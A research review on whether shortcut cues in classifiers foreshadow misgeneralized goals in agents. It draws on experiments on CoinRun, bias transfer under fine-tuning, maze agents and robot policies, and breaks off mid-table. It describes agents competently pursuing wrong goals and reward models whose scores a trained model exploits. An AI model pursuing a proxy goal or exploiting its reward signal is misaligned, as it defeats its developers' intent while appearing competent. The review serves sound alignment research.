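The best reason for the wide reading is that the coin agent is built much like an image classifier. Its network has no memory and selects a move for each frame of the game, much as a classifier selects a label for each image. The agent seems to have a purpose because this network runs repeatedly in a world that responds to its moves. If the agent's behaviour justifies saying that this network pursues the right-hand end, it is hard to see why a classifier's behaviour could never justify saying that it pursues letters.

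*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test of agency. It defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat fails this test because it would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if the heater had begun to cool the air. The paper notes that a trained reinforcement-learning policy generally fails too, since its weights no longer change, and would count the training process as the agent. The test therefore excludes both the X-ray classifier and the coin agent, the standard example of a wrong goal, so it can't separate shortcuts from wrong goals.

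The best support for the narrow reading is an argument about competence. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, imagine an agent that plans with two learned models, one that predicts the results of each action and one that scores those results. Improving the predictions would probably make the agent less clumsy. But if the scores are systematically biased, better predictions can make matters worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong result. Fixing capability errors can therefore worsen a goal error, which is a good practical reason to distinguish the two.

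Capabilities and goals are much harder to separate in a classifier than in a reinforcement learning agent. Langosco and colleagues make this point about supervised learning (training on labelled examples) in general. In reinforcement learning, they can roughly identify capabilities with understanding how the environment works and goals with the reward. A classifier may also make more mistakes as it gets better at reading faint letters, but that is skill at detecting the cue itself. The coin agent's skill at jumping over obstacles would serve either goal, and the danger of a wrong goal comes from general skills like this.

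The idea can also become empty, because any fixed rule is optimal for the "goal" of giving the answers it gives. Shah and colleagues try to exclude such cases by requiring a non-trivial task, but they do not define "non-trivial".

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure of how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. Suppose an X-ray classifier outputs "pneumonia" exactly when letters are present. If letters and disease always coincide, the classifier scores log 2, about 0.69, for both "match the letters" and "match the disease". On a crossed test set, where half the patients with letters and half of those without are ill, it still scores 0.69 for the letters but 0 for the disease.

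The maximum score grows with the number of choices. One yes-or-no answer can score at most 0.69, while a run of 100 steps with four possible moves at each can score up to 100 × log 4, about 139. This fits the intuition that an agent's behaviour has more to explain than a single diagnosis. However, treating 200 X-rays as one long problem gives the same maximum, so the maximum alone does not distinguish agents from classifiers. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. The classifier can score above zero for the goal of making its answer agree with the letters, but not for the goal of having letters on the X-rays.

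In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) doubt that any measure can settle such questions objectively, partly because goals can be specified ever more finely. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and a mouse may want this piece of cheese or any cheese. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a strong objection to the claim that a system's goal has one true description. It matters less when two candidate goals predict different behaviour in a feasible test, as "go right" and "go to the wall" did.

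The third premise of the argument, that inherited features can set what a system pursues, means something different on each reading. On the wide reading, it is true of any classifier that relies on an inherited cue, but it gives no reason to expect skilful action towards a bad outcome. On the narrow reading, the premise would be alarming if true, but experiments on classifiers cannot establish it. Citing classifiers as evidence for a concern about agents therefore changes the meaning of "goal" partway through the argument.

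### Three hard cases

The first case is an X-ray classifier that follows printed text. On the narrow reading it has a wrong decision rule, since "if letters, report disease" is the kind of fixed rule that Langosco and colleagues call a device. Shah and colleagues would call it a wrong goal if brief retraining could make the classifier detect the disease from the lungs. If the X-ray goes on to a program that orders treatment, the harm may be serious, but that does not make the rule a goal.

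A robot that goes to the wrong bowl because of the camera angle (a later section describes such an experiment) is closer to the coin agent, since it carries out a whole movement. We can test whether the bowl is its target by moving the wrong bowl while the arm is on its way. If the arm corrects its course and reaches the bowl, the bowl is its target. If it finishes the original movement and misses, the camera angle has only triggered a learned movement.

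An arm that corrects its course might still have the right goal and have mistaken one bowl for the other. Langosco and colleagues would still count this as goal misgeneralization, because they include an agent that fails to recognise the coin in a new place and competently goes somewhere else. A stricter test, based on Ngo and colleagues' argument, is to improve the arm's perception and change nothing else. If the arm then goes to the right bowl, the fault was in its capability. If it identifies both bowls correctly and still goes to the wrong one, the narrow reading fully applies.

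A reward model that gives higher scores to one family of words is harder to classify, because it takes no actions. It scores another model's outputs, and training pushes that other model towards high scores. Suppose people correctly marked the better answer in each pair, the better answers happened to contain certain words, and the reward model learned to score the words. On the wide reading, the reward model has misgeneralized its goal, while on the narrow reading it has a wrong scoring rule.

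If the model trained on those scores fills its answers with the favoured words, it is doing what it was rewarded for. Langosco and colleagues call this reward misspecification and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization, in which the system scores poorly on its own training reward. One shortcut can therefore be a generalization error in the reward model and a specification error for the model trained with it. The trained model also needs to be checked for the same preference, since the coin agent ran through the wall even though its own critic scored the spot in front of it highest.

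### Three senses of "precursor"

Someone who calls a Clever Hans feature a "precursor" of a wrong goal may mean an analogy, a shared mechanism or an earlier cause.

An analogy requires only that the two cases have the same structure. In both, something irrelevant accompanies the right answer or the reward during training but later stops predicting it. The source tag on the horse photographs and the right-hand end of the CoinRun levels both fit, so the analogy holds. It can suggest experiments, such as crossed tests for agents, but it gives no reason to expect a model with one fault to develop the other.

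If shortcuts in classifiers and proxies in agents share a mechanism, the same features of training should produce both. To show this, researchers would have to change one factor at a time, such as how often the cue and the goal disagree or how easy the cue is to detect, and find that both faults respond alike. The proofs about ambiguous training support a common cause because they apply equally to labels and actions. The finding that a few levels with a misplaced coin largely repaired the coin agent also supports it, since this is the expected result if ambiguity caused the fault.

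Ambiguity does not determine which of the competing solutions a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. Lampinen and colleagues found that the feature a network learns first is not always the one it represents most strongly. An inspector would need a mechanism precise enough to predict which of these two features an agent's choices will follow.

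An earlier cause is a feature of the base model that leads a system built on it to have the wrong goal. To identify one, researchers have to trace the system from its base model to the finished agent. They could take two base models that differ, as far as possible, only in how strongly they represent the cue, and fine-tune both in the same way on tasks where the cue and the goal coincide. A crossed test would then show whether the agent from the model with the stronger cue pursues the cue more often. If the base model's representation is responsible, weakening it before fine-tuning should reduce the difference. Finding the cue in both the base model and the finished agent would not be enough, because the agent could have learned it from the fine-tuning data.

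The coin and keys experiments cannot provide this evidence because their agents, like the Pinball network, learned inside the game. Experiments that vary the earlier stages of training come closer to providing it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's training history predicts its behaviour in unfamiliar environments, using agents from more than 100 different training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 such environments. Inspecting a base model for future wrong goals depends on this causal sense of "precursor", which first requires the feature to survive fine-tuning.

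## Which features survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's response to a cue only through the training examples. A cue that never occurs in those examples may keep the influence it had in the base model, while a cue that occurs independently of the label tends to lose it. Differences in where the cue occurred in the fine-tuning data explain much of the apparent conflict between experiments on inherited bias.

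### Why an absent cue keeps its weight

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the mechanism with a model that has a single layer. It computes a score *w*·*x*, much as the last layer of the X-ray program does, and turns the score into a probability with the function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). For an example with inputs *x* and a label *y* of 0 or 1, training changes the weights by

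Δ*w* = −η [σ(*w*·*x*) − *y*] *x*

where η, the learning rate, is a small constant. The bracket contains a single number, the error, so the change is always a multiple of *x*. However long training lasts, the total change is a sum of multiples of the fine-tuning inputs (in mathematical terms, it lies in their span). If the cue's entry in *x* is 0 in every example, its weight changes by 0 at every step.

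Suppose the X-ray program has two inputs. The first measures signs of disease in the lungs and is negative for healthy lungs. The second is 1 if the picture has letters on it and 0 if not. Pretraining gives these inputs weights of 0.5 and 2. The supplier then fine-tunes on X-rays without letters, which raises the lung weight to 3 and leaves the letter weight at 2. A healthy patient's X-ray with letters, (−0.5, 1), now scores 3 × (−0.5) + 2 × 1 = +0.5, so the program wrongly reports disease.

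The same rule applies to combinations of inputs. If a representation has 2,048 numbers and the supplier has 500 X-rays, training can change the last layer's weights in at most 500 independent directions and leaves at least 1,548 unchanged.

Many training procedures also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step multiplies the weights by 0.999, a weight that nothing else changes falls to about 37% of its value after 1,000 steps, so the weight on the letters falls from 2 to about 0.74. If the examples keep the weight on the lungs at 3, the healthy X-ray scores −1.5 + 0.74 = −0.76, and the program classifies it correctly. But fine-tuning is often too short for weight decay to have this effect. In an experiment on cats and dogs described below, the settings imply about 100 steps, which would shrink the weights by less than 0.1% in total.

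Putting letters on half the X-rays, regardless of diagnosis, works better. Suppose half the patients are ill, and the lung reading is +0.5 for every ill patient and −0.5 for every healthy one. With a weight of 3 on the lung reading and 2 on the letters, a healthy patient's X-ray with letters scores 0.5, which gives a 62% probability of disease. At a learning rate of 0.1, this error lowers the weight on the letters by 0.062. An ill patient's X-ray with letters scores 3.5, which gives a probability of 97%, so it raises the weight by only 0.003. The weight on the letters keeps falling until the two errors are equal, which happens only at 0.

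In a deep network the rule holds at every layer, with *x* as the previous layer's output. But few parts of a network respond to just one thing, so training on pictures without letters still shifts some of the weights through which letters affect the output. For a whole encoder, the derivation therefore describes only a tendency.

In frozen-feature transfer, the new last layer inherits no weight on the cue, but the encoder still responds to it. Adding letters to a picture changes its representation from *z* to *z* + *c*, which changes the score by *w*·*c*, where *w* is the new layer's weight vector. If *c* resembles the difference between ill and healthy patients' representations, the new layer will respond to letters even though they were absent from its training data.

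Inherited cues can also combine with new ones. Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a duck classifier in *LEVI*. Most ducks in the fine-tuning photographs are white, and the pretrained model already responds to backgrounds, so the fine-tuned classifier may rely on both whiteness and ponds. They also fine-tuned a language model to recommend films and products, then tested it under 20 changes of conditions. It did worse than both the pretrained model and a model trained only on the new data. They expected this result if the model relied on both sets of cues, but the comparison doesn't identify the cues.

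### Planted squares, dogs and faces

Salman and colleagues tested inheritance in real networks by planting a cue in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog photographs and trained an encoder on the altered dataset. They then adapted the encoder to other datasets, none of which contained the square, and measured how often adding a square turned a right answer into a wrong one. They compared this rate with that of an encoder trained on unaltered photographs.

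When the encoder was frozen, the planted square consistently misled the final classifiers. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Planting the square on more dogs made the original ImageNet classifier more sensitive to it, but did not clearly affect how sensitive the fine-tuned classifiers were. Measuring the original classifier's sensitivity to the square therefore could not have predicted which fine-tuned classifiers it would mislead most.

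These experiments used a small network, ResNet-18. When Salman and colleagues tried other architectures, the square again misled classifiers built on frozen encoders, but after full fine-tuning the other architectures were all less sensitive to it than ResNet-18. The result for frozen encoders therefore holds more generally.

They also tried the remedy that follows from the arithmetic, adding the square at random to fine-tuning pictures across all classes. This removed the inherited effect under full fine-tuning but did not fully remove it when the encoder was frozen. This is probably because a last layer can ignore the square only by ignoring *c*, the direction in which the square shifts the representation, and the layer may need that direction for its task.

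A yellow square is an artificial cue, so Salman and colleagues repeated the test with people as the cue. They trained a classifier on photographs in which dogs, but never cats, appeared with people. They then fine-tuned it on photographs of 485 dogs and 485 cats without people. The fine-tuned classifier was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether or not the encoder had been frozen. As in the X-ray example, the fine-tuning data contained no information about the cue.

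Their experiment with faces is harder to explain this way. The original task was to tell old faces from young ones, using 4,000 old men and 4,000 young women but only 1,000 old women and 1,000 young men. The fine-tuning data completely separated age from gender. One version had 5,000 young and 5,000 old women, and another had 2,500 faces in each of the four groups. In every version, the model first trained on skewed data remained more sensitive to gender than one first trained on balanced data, even under full fine-tuning. Balancing the new data had removed the planted square but not this more natural cue. This may be because the visible signs of age and gender overlap in a face, so training can't discard one without affecting the other. Judging by the settings, training also ran for only about 200 steps, which may have been too few.

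Finally, they looked for cues that ImageNet already contains. A chain-link pattern pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards the answer "chainlink fence", and a yellow disc pushes it towards "tennis ball". They fine-tuned an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, none of them fences or tennis balls, then overlaid one of the two patterns on every test picture. The fine-tuned model's answers shifted heavily towards particular classes, while those of a model trained only on CIFAR-10 stayed spread almost evenly. Fine-tuning had not removed the sensitivity to these patterns, which none of the training pictures addressed. But the fine-tuned model could no longer answer "fence", so it inherited the sensitivity to the pattern without the original association.

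### Fine-tuning data that overwrite a bias

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They deliberately trained a biased base model to tell men from women, then fine-tuned all its weights on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise one of 11 attributes, such as earrings. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false-positive rate, the share of people without the attribute whom the classifier labels as having it. For seven attributes, the biased base model led to no more bias than the most biased of three control models, but it led to more for the other four (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes).

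Inheritance was more likely if the attribute correlated strongly with gender in the new data, if it was harder to detect than gender, or if the fine-tuning set was small. The biased and control models became equally biased at around 512 pictures for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Gender was visible in all these pictures, so each additional one could correct the classifier's use of it. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, ordinary pictures would not have included the cue, however many were added.

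The researchers then changed the fine-tuning data for several widely used base models. In the original data, women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. The table shows the results for MoCo, an encoder trained without labels, when they raised this share by either finding new pictures or giving some existing ones more weight. Accuracy is the area under the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The gap is the false-positive rate for men minus the rate for women, in percentage points.

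| Women among people with bags | AUC, new pictures | Gap, new pictures | AUC, reweighted | Gap, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.892 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.886 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

Raising the share to 30% cut the gap by two-fifths with almost no loss of accuracy, but the paper's title is somewhat stronger than this result. Nobody had trained MoCo to separate men from women, and the data with the 20% share would teach any model to associate bags with men. An unknown part of the 46 points therefore came from the fine-tuning data, and changing those data removed that part at its source. The table shows that a developer can reduce the total bias with almost no loss of accuracy, but not how much of that bias the base model contributed.

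A second experiment tested a weakness of the base model more directly. An encoder trained on ImageNet, whose pictures come mostly from richer countries, recognised 8.4% of household objects in a geographically diverse collection, against 13.1% for an encoder trained on varied pictures. Wang and Russakovsky had fine-tuned both on 128 pictures, 10% of them from the diverse collection. When they raised that share to 20%, which meant about 13 more pictures from the collection, the ImageNet encoder reached 21.7%.

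Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers, since they always fine-tuned the whole network. That explains the result for the planted square, but Salman and colleagues also found inherited biases after full fine-tuning, both for dogs with people and for faces. The dog result is explained by the cat and dog data, which contained no people. The face results still conflict, because both teams used celebrity faces in which gender was visible. The original task may explain the difference. Salman and colleagues' base model had already learned the wrong rule for age, while Wang and Russakovsky's had learned about gender but not about earrings or bags under the eyes.

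### Biographies and toxic comments

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested inheritance in RoBERTa, a language model. They fine-tuned it to infer people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, and to recognise toxic comments among nearly 130,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions. Before fine-tuning, they altered the model by adding noise to its word representations, removing those representations' associations with social groups, or randomising all its weights.

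Removing gender associations before fine-tuning made little difference to bias in the biography task. However strongly they were removed, the fine-tuned classifier was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she". Without any pretraining, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 80.4%, but the pattern of bias across occupations stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93.

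A regression compared the influence of the base model with that of the fine-tuning data. Reducing the base model's gender association by as much as the treatment did for nurses went with a change of about 0.5% in the ratio of recognition rates for "she" and "he" biographies. A 10% increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation went with a 6.5% change. The gap between the two influences was smaller for toxic comments, where a one-standard-deviation rise in the base model's negative associations with a group went with 3.7% more false alarms, and a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group went with 6.3% more.

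Simple corrections to the fine-tuning data did not solve the problem. Balancing the "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation left the pattern of bias almost unchanged. Deleting every comment that mentioned one of 50 terms for social groups, such as "gay", worked only for the network without pretraining. The pretrained model still classified the single word "gay" as toxic. Steed and colleagues suggest that it had learned this association from pejorative uses of the word on the web.

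The failed deletion is consistent with the calculation for a cue that is absent from the fine-tuning data. Removing a word from that data also removes the examples that could have corrected the base model's response to it. To correct the response to an inherited cue, a developer needs examples that contain the cue and have the right label.

Xue, Payani and colleagues (2023), in *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing*, propose a way to create examples that break a misleading correlation. If flames appear only in photographs of lighters, their method blends a photograph of a lit lighter into pictures from every other class and keeps those pictures' original labels, so that a flame no longer indicates a lighter. They also tested the method on detecting toxic comments, after removing all the harmless comments about one demographic group. Accuracy on the group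 classified least accurately was 62.8%, against 18.4% for the best competing method. The developer still has to know about the misleading cue in advance.

It is less clear why balancing the biographies failed. Biographies of male and female surgeons may differ in ways that make one set harder to classify, even if there are equal numbers of each. *From Global to Local* (2025), which studies social bias in CLIP, distinguishes unequal performance between groups from reliance on a misleading correlation. Steed and colleagues measured unequal performance, while adding a square or a fence to a picture tests for reliance on a misleading correlation. Their regression is therefore evidence about who suffers from a classifier's errors, but it doesn't show that inherited cues are generally weak.

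### Which of two features a model adopts

Often the representation contains both the cue and the proper feature, and both fit the fine-tuning data. For example, researchers can extract who did what to whom in a sentence from the representation of BERT, another language model, with more than 90% accuracy. Yet after BERT was fine-tuned to predict whether one sentence implies another, it predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words.

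Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose that the outcome depends on how easily training can extract each feature and on how many examples show the cue without the proper feature. They measure ease of extraction in bits. A classifier learns to detect the feature from a small block of examples and then predicts the labels in the next, larger block. Each label costs −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer. The procedure repeats with ever more training data, and the total cost is the feature's minimum description length, or MDL. Easily extracted features have a low MDL, so the ratio

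MDL(cue) / MDL(proper feature)

is above 1 when the proper feature is easier to extract than the cue.

They first trained a small network on sequences of ten numbers, using the presence of the number 2 as the cue. When the proper feature was the presence of the number 1, which was about as easy to extract as the cue, the network made no errors once 0.1% of its training examples contained the cue without the proper feature. When the proper feature was a match between the first and last numbers, which was harder to extract (its MDL was about a thousand times the cue's), the network kept making errors even when a large share of examples contradicted the cue.

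"Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models" tested models on 20 pairs of features in English sentences, each made up of a proper feature and a misleading cue. In one pair, the proper feature was agreement between verb and subject, and the cue was an opening word such as "often". The study measured the smallest share of counterexamples in the training data at which a model became almost perfect. This share tended to be smaller when the proper feature was easier to extract relative to the cue, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the proper feature was easier to extract than the cue, the models used it even if the two coincided in every training example.

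Lovering and colleagues note that they have not shown the relationship to be causal, since they did not vary a feature's extractability before fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the same measure to language models trained on rewards and reports the preference in its title.

In 2026, experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, extended the idea by ranking 37 features. For each pair of features, the experimenters fine-tuned the model on texts in which the two coincided, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then gave it texts with the pairing swapped, in this example Spanish prose and English code, which it sorted by language. From many such contests they estimated a "strength" for each feature, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two strengths predicts how firmly the model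 follows one feature over the other. For pairs left out of the estimate, the strengths predicted the winner 92.4% of the time after fine-tuning, and 96.5% of the time for probes on the unchanged base model.

For probes there is a simple explanation. Suppose one feature shifts the representation by *a* and the other by *b*. In the training texts they occur together, so the probe's weights point roughly along *a* + *b*. For a text with the first feature but not the second, the score is proportional to

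(*a* + *b*)·(*a* − *b*) = |*a*|² − |*b*|²

and the probe follows whichever feature shifts the representation further. In a frozen representation, then, dominance predicts use when the two features coincide perfectly in training.

Full fine-tuning is less predictable from the representation. The rank correlation between features' strengths for probes and for fine-tuning was only 0.63. A planted nonsense string, for example, influenced fine-tuning far more than its small effect on the representation suggested. The size of the shift in the representation at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer, predicted fine-tuning better (0.85) than the average shift over the passage (0.63). Lovering and colleagues' measure partly avoids this problem by letting the whole network change while it learns to detect each feature. But that makes it more a trial run of fine-tuning than a test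 of the base model, and it requires knowing both features in advance.

Lovering and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in the training data, while the newer experiments found that the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share. Lovering's sentence experiments always started from 2,000 examples, so number and share rose together and the results can't separate their effects. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) is consistent with either finding. It found that pretrained models resist spurious cues by generalizing from a few counterexamples, and that when these were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch on the same task.

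A single strength for each feature doesn't fully explain which one the model learns. The model learned mood when the training texts were either confident and happy or hesitant and sad, but it learned confidence when they were either confident and sad or hesitant and happy. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect lies may instead learn an incidental feature of the examples. Such features were stronger under fine-tuning in a larger model with 27 billion parameters, though most only modestly. AI tools did most of the work on this project. Its human author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, but gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being right.

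### Evidence from larger language models

Recent work on large language models often assumes inheritance or infers it from correlations. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Apple researchers report that a model's biases before and after prompting correlate strongly. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender when the task was to identify who a pronoun refers to, and at least 0.69 for religion in question answering. Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so these biases persisted without any fine-tuning that could have overwritten them.

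*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) comes closer to a test. It reports that weight changes trained to reduce stereotypes in the Llama and Mistral base models also worked in versions that developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. That is good evidence that instruction tuning left much of the mechanism behind these stereotypes in place. The paper also concludes that ordinary fine-tuning can't modify these biases, which doesn't follow, because general instruction data may contain few examples that contradict a stereotype.

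If such corrections transfer reliably, that is a reason to repair the base model once instead of repairing every product. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also recommends this approach, citing earlier evidence that reducing bias in a base model reduces it in models built from it. Steed and colleagues consider that evidence compatible with their own results because the earlier method added a round of fine-tuning to reduce bias, while theirs edited word representations.

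Fine-tuning can also make a model favor a feature that was only available in the base model. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how the person who assembles a dataset can determine both its task and an accompanying trait, such as the persona in which the answers are written. Ordinary training doesn't separate the two. Because every example has the same persona, the model becomes more likely to adopt it on all prompts, including ones unrelated to the task. The base model supplies a range of personas, and the new data determine which one is strengthened. Someone who inspected only the base model might find that persona without being able to predict that a customer's data would strengthen it.

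### Errors that later training may not reach

Some alignment researchers made a broader argument when GPT-3 was the leading large language model. They said that a pretrained model may learn which things go together without learning which cause which, because it learns passively from a fixed record of events and never acts. They call this causal confusion and expect it to matter most when developers turn a predictive model into a system that makes decisions.

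In one example, people wear shorts and buy ice cream when the sun shines, but the data don't record the weather. Suppose someone in shorts buys ice cream with a probability of 90% on a sunny day and 25% on a cloudy one. In a place where 80% of the days on which people wear shorts are sunny, the overall probability that someone in shorts buys ice cream is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 77%. In a place where only 20% are sunny, it is 38%. More data from the first place will not produce the right figure for the second, and combining data from both gives an average that is wrong for each. A system that tries to sell ice cream by handing out shorts makes a worse mistake, because it treats a sign of good weather as a cause of sales.

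Further training might not correct a system's reliance on misleading correlations. The researchers worry that fine-tuning on new passive data would replace the old ones with others that happen to hold in the new setting. The system would then do well until conditions changed again.

One of several objections to the argument is that text explicitly teaches a lot about cause and effect, from everyday explanations to scientific papers. People also learn most of their science from reading, not from their own experiments. A model could therefore learn that sunny weather explains why people wear shorts and eat ice cream, while also learning the correlation between the two, and fine-tuning through interaction could improve its judgement. This is a strong reply to the claim that passive training can't teach causal knowledge. It is a weaker reply to doubts about whether the model will use that knowledge,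 because BERT's representation also contained the information it needed to tell who followed whom.

Another objection is that a deep network can infer hidden variables, such as the weather from mentions of sunscreen. The researchers answered that without experiments or labels, the model can't determine which of its inferred variables are right. That seems too strong for the weather example, since other texts describe the weather directly, but it holds for variables that leave no trace in the data. A third critic expected causal explanations to prevail in larger models because they compress the data better than a collection of shallow correlations, but a model might keep both.

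Critics also pointed out that retraining only the last layer on balanced data can make an image classifier use the proper feature. This shows that some pretrained encoders already contain that feature, as Barlow Twins did for fish, although Salman and colleagues' frozen encoders show that the repair can be incomplete. Both sides agreed that online training, in which the system acts and learns from the results, might solve more of the problem, and that the amount needed was an open question. The system can learn from such training that handing out shorts does not raise sales, but only if it tries handing them out.

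## Agents whose goals depend on earlier training

An agent can keep pursuing a goal it learned in an earlier stage of training. The clearest evidence comes from small maze agents, because the experimenters controlled every stage. Robots and language-model agents are more relevant to the argument about shared base models, since they start from large pretrained models, but it is harder to tell how that earlier training affected their behaviour.

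### Preferences left over from a first goal

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Ross Brown and Edward James Young trained agents to find an object in an 8-by-8 maze. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, giving twelve possible goals. Brown and Young first trained twelve agents, one on each goal. They then trained eight copies of each agent on a second goal, one copy for each red or black object. This produced 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

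In the test, each maze contained two objects, and the experimenters recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They tested each of 276 pairs in 100 mazes. Some objects had a color (green) or one of two shapes that none of the 108 agents had seen before. The agents had only seen one object at a time, so training did not determine how they should choose between two, and they could have wandered about or chosen inconsistently.

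Most of the choices were consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score *V*, much like a chess rating, so that the probability of choosing *A* over *B* depended only on *V*(*A*) − *V*(*B*). An agent with such scores that prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* must also prefer *A* to *C*. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest, with 89.7% accuracy. This figure excludes near-ties and is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, many of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

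The agents' preferences depended on the first goal as well as the second. One agent that learned to find a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The pattern held on average when Brown and Young compared two-stage agents that differed only in one feature of the first goal.

When the two goals had a feature in common, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Psychologists call this effect blocking in animals, where a signal that already predicts the reward prevents the animal from learning about a new one. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably, but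 order made little difference when the goals shared no feature.

Shape generally had more influence than colour. Crosses were the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, while the agent trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Langosco and colleagues' gem-and-line agent had followed colour over shape, so an inspector could not apply one fixed ranking to every agent.

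### How the first stage shapes the second

Brown and Young explain these effects with a small model. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the agent's network with ten numbers, *w*, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object with features φ has the value *v* = φ·*Sw*. The matrix *S* determines how quickly training raises the value of each feature and how far training on one feature affects another. The agent reaches the goal with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)), and each stage of training adjusts *w* to increase

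*J* = *p* + τ*h*(*p*), where *h*(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability of success. The second is largest when *p* is one half, so it keeps the agent from becoming completely reliable, which real agents are not. The constant τ sets the balance between the two terms. *J* reaches its maximum when *v* = 1/τ, so a stage of training stops changing the preferences once the goal has that value.

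In the simplest case, training raises all features equally fast and none affects another. If τ is 0.5, each stage continues until the features of its goal add up to 2. An agent that starts from zero and trains on a red diamond ends the first stage with 1 for red and 1 for diamond. At the start of the second stage, the red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. Training adds only 1 more, divided equally between red and cross.

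| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last row shows all the effects that the experiments found. Red has become stronger, crosses have half the value they would have had, and diamonds have kept their value because the later training contained no diamonds. Letters kept their weight in the X-ray program for the same reason, since its later training contained no letters. If the second-stage mazes also contain an unrewarded diamond, the model's update gains a term that lowers the diamond's value.

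The model correctly predicted which object an agent preferred in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that ignored the first stage was correct in 77.3%, so the training history matters. But a version that included both goals and ignored their order reached 87.1%. The order therefore explains little of the variation across all agents, though it can matter a lot for an individual pair of goals.

The maze experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn a new goal competently and still have preferences from an old one, which appear only when the situation offers a choice. Its first goals were not Clever Hans features, though, because the blue diamond was exactly what the first stage rewarded. The networks also began with random weights, so the first stage stands in for pretraining. Each agent came from a single training run with one type of network.

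### Robots that follow the camera

Robot developers start from pretrained models. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. Its backbone is a pretrained vision-language model, which developers train further on demonstrations of robot tasks. They hope the robot will inherit the backbone's understanding of language.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, fine-tuned several vision-language-action models on the same demonstrations of two simulated tasks. Each task required a robot arm to pick up a bowl from a different place, and each was always shown from its own camera angle. The arm could therefore succeed in training by recognising the angle and ignoring the instruction. The test swapped the two camera angles. The shortcut rate was the share of test attempts in which the arm went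 for the bowl paired with that camera angle in training.

The table gives average percentages from three training runs with the largest difference between the camera angles. "Scrubbed" refers to a corrective training method explained below.

| Policy | Shortcut rate | Shortcut rate, scrubbed | Crossed success | Crossed success, scrubbed | Ordinary success | Ordinary success, scrubbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
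| SmolVLA | 0 | 0 | 10 | 73 | 62 | 74 |
| SmolVLA-VLM | 17 | 0 | 4 | 64 | 34 | 66 |
| SmolVLA-V1 | 45 | 0 | 4 | 64 | 37 | 66 |
| MiniVLA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 26 | 50 | 44 |
| π0 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 70 | 69 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 28 | 0 | 28 | 66 | 45 |

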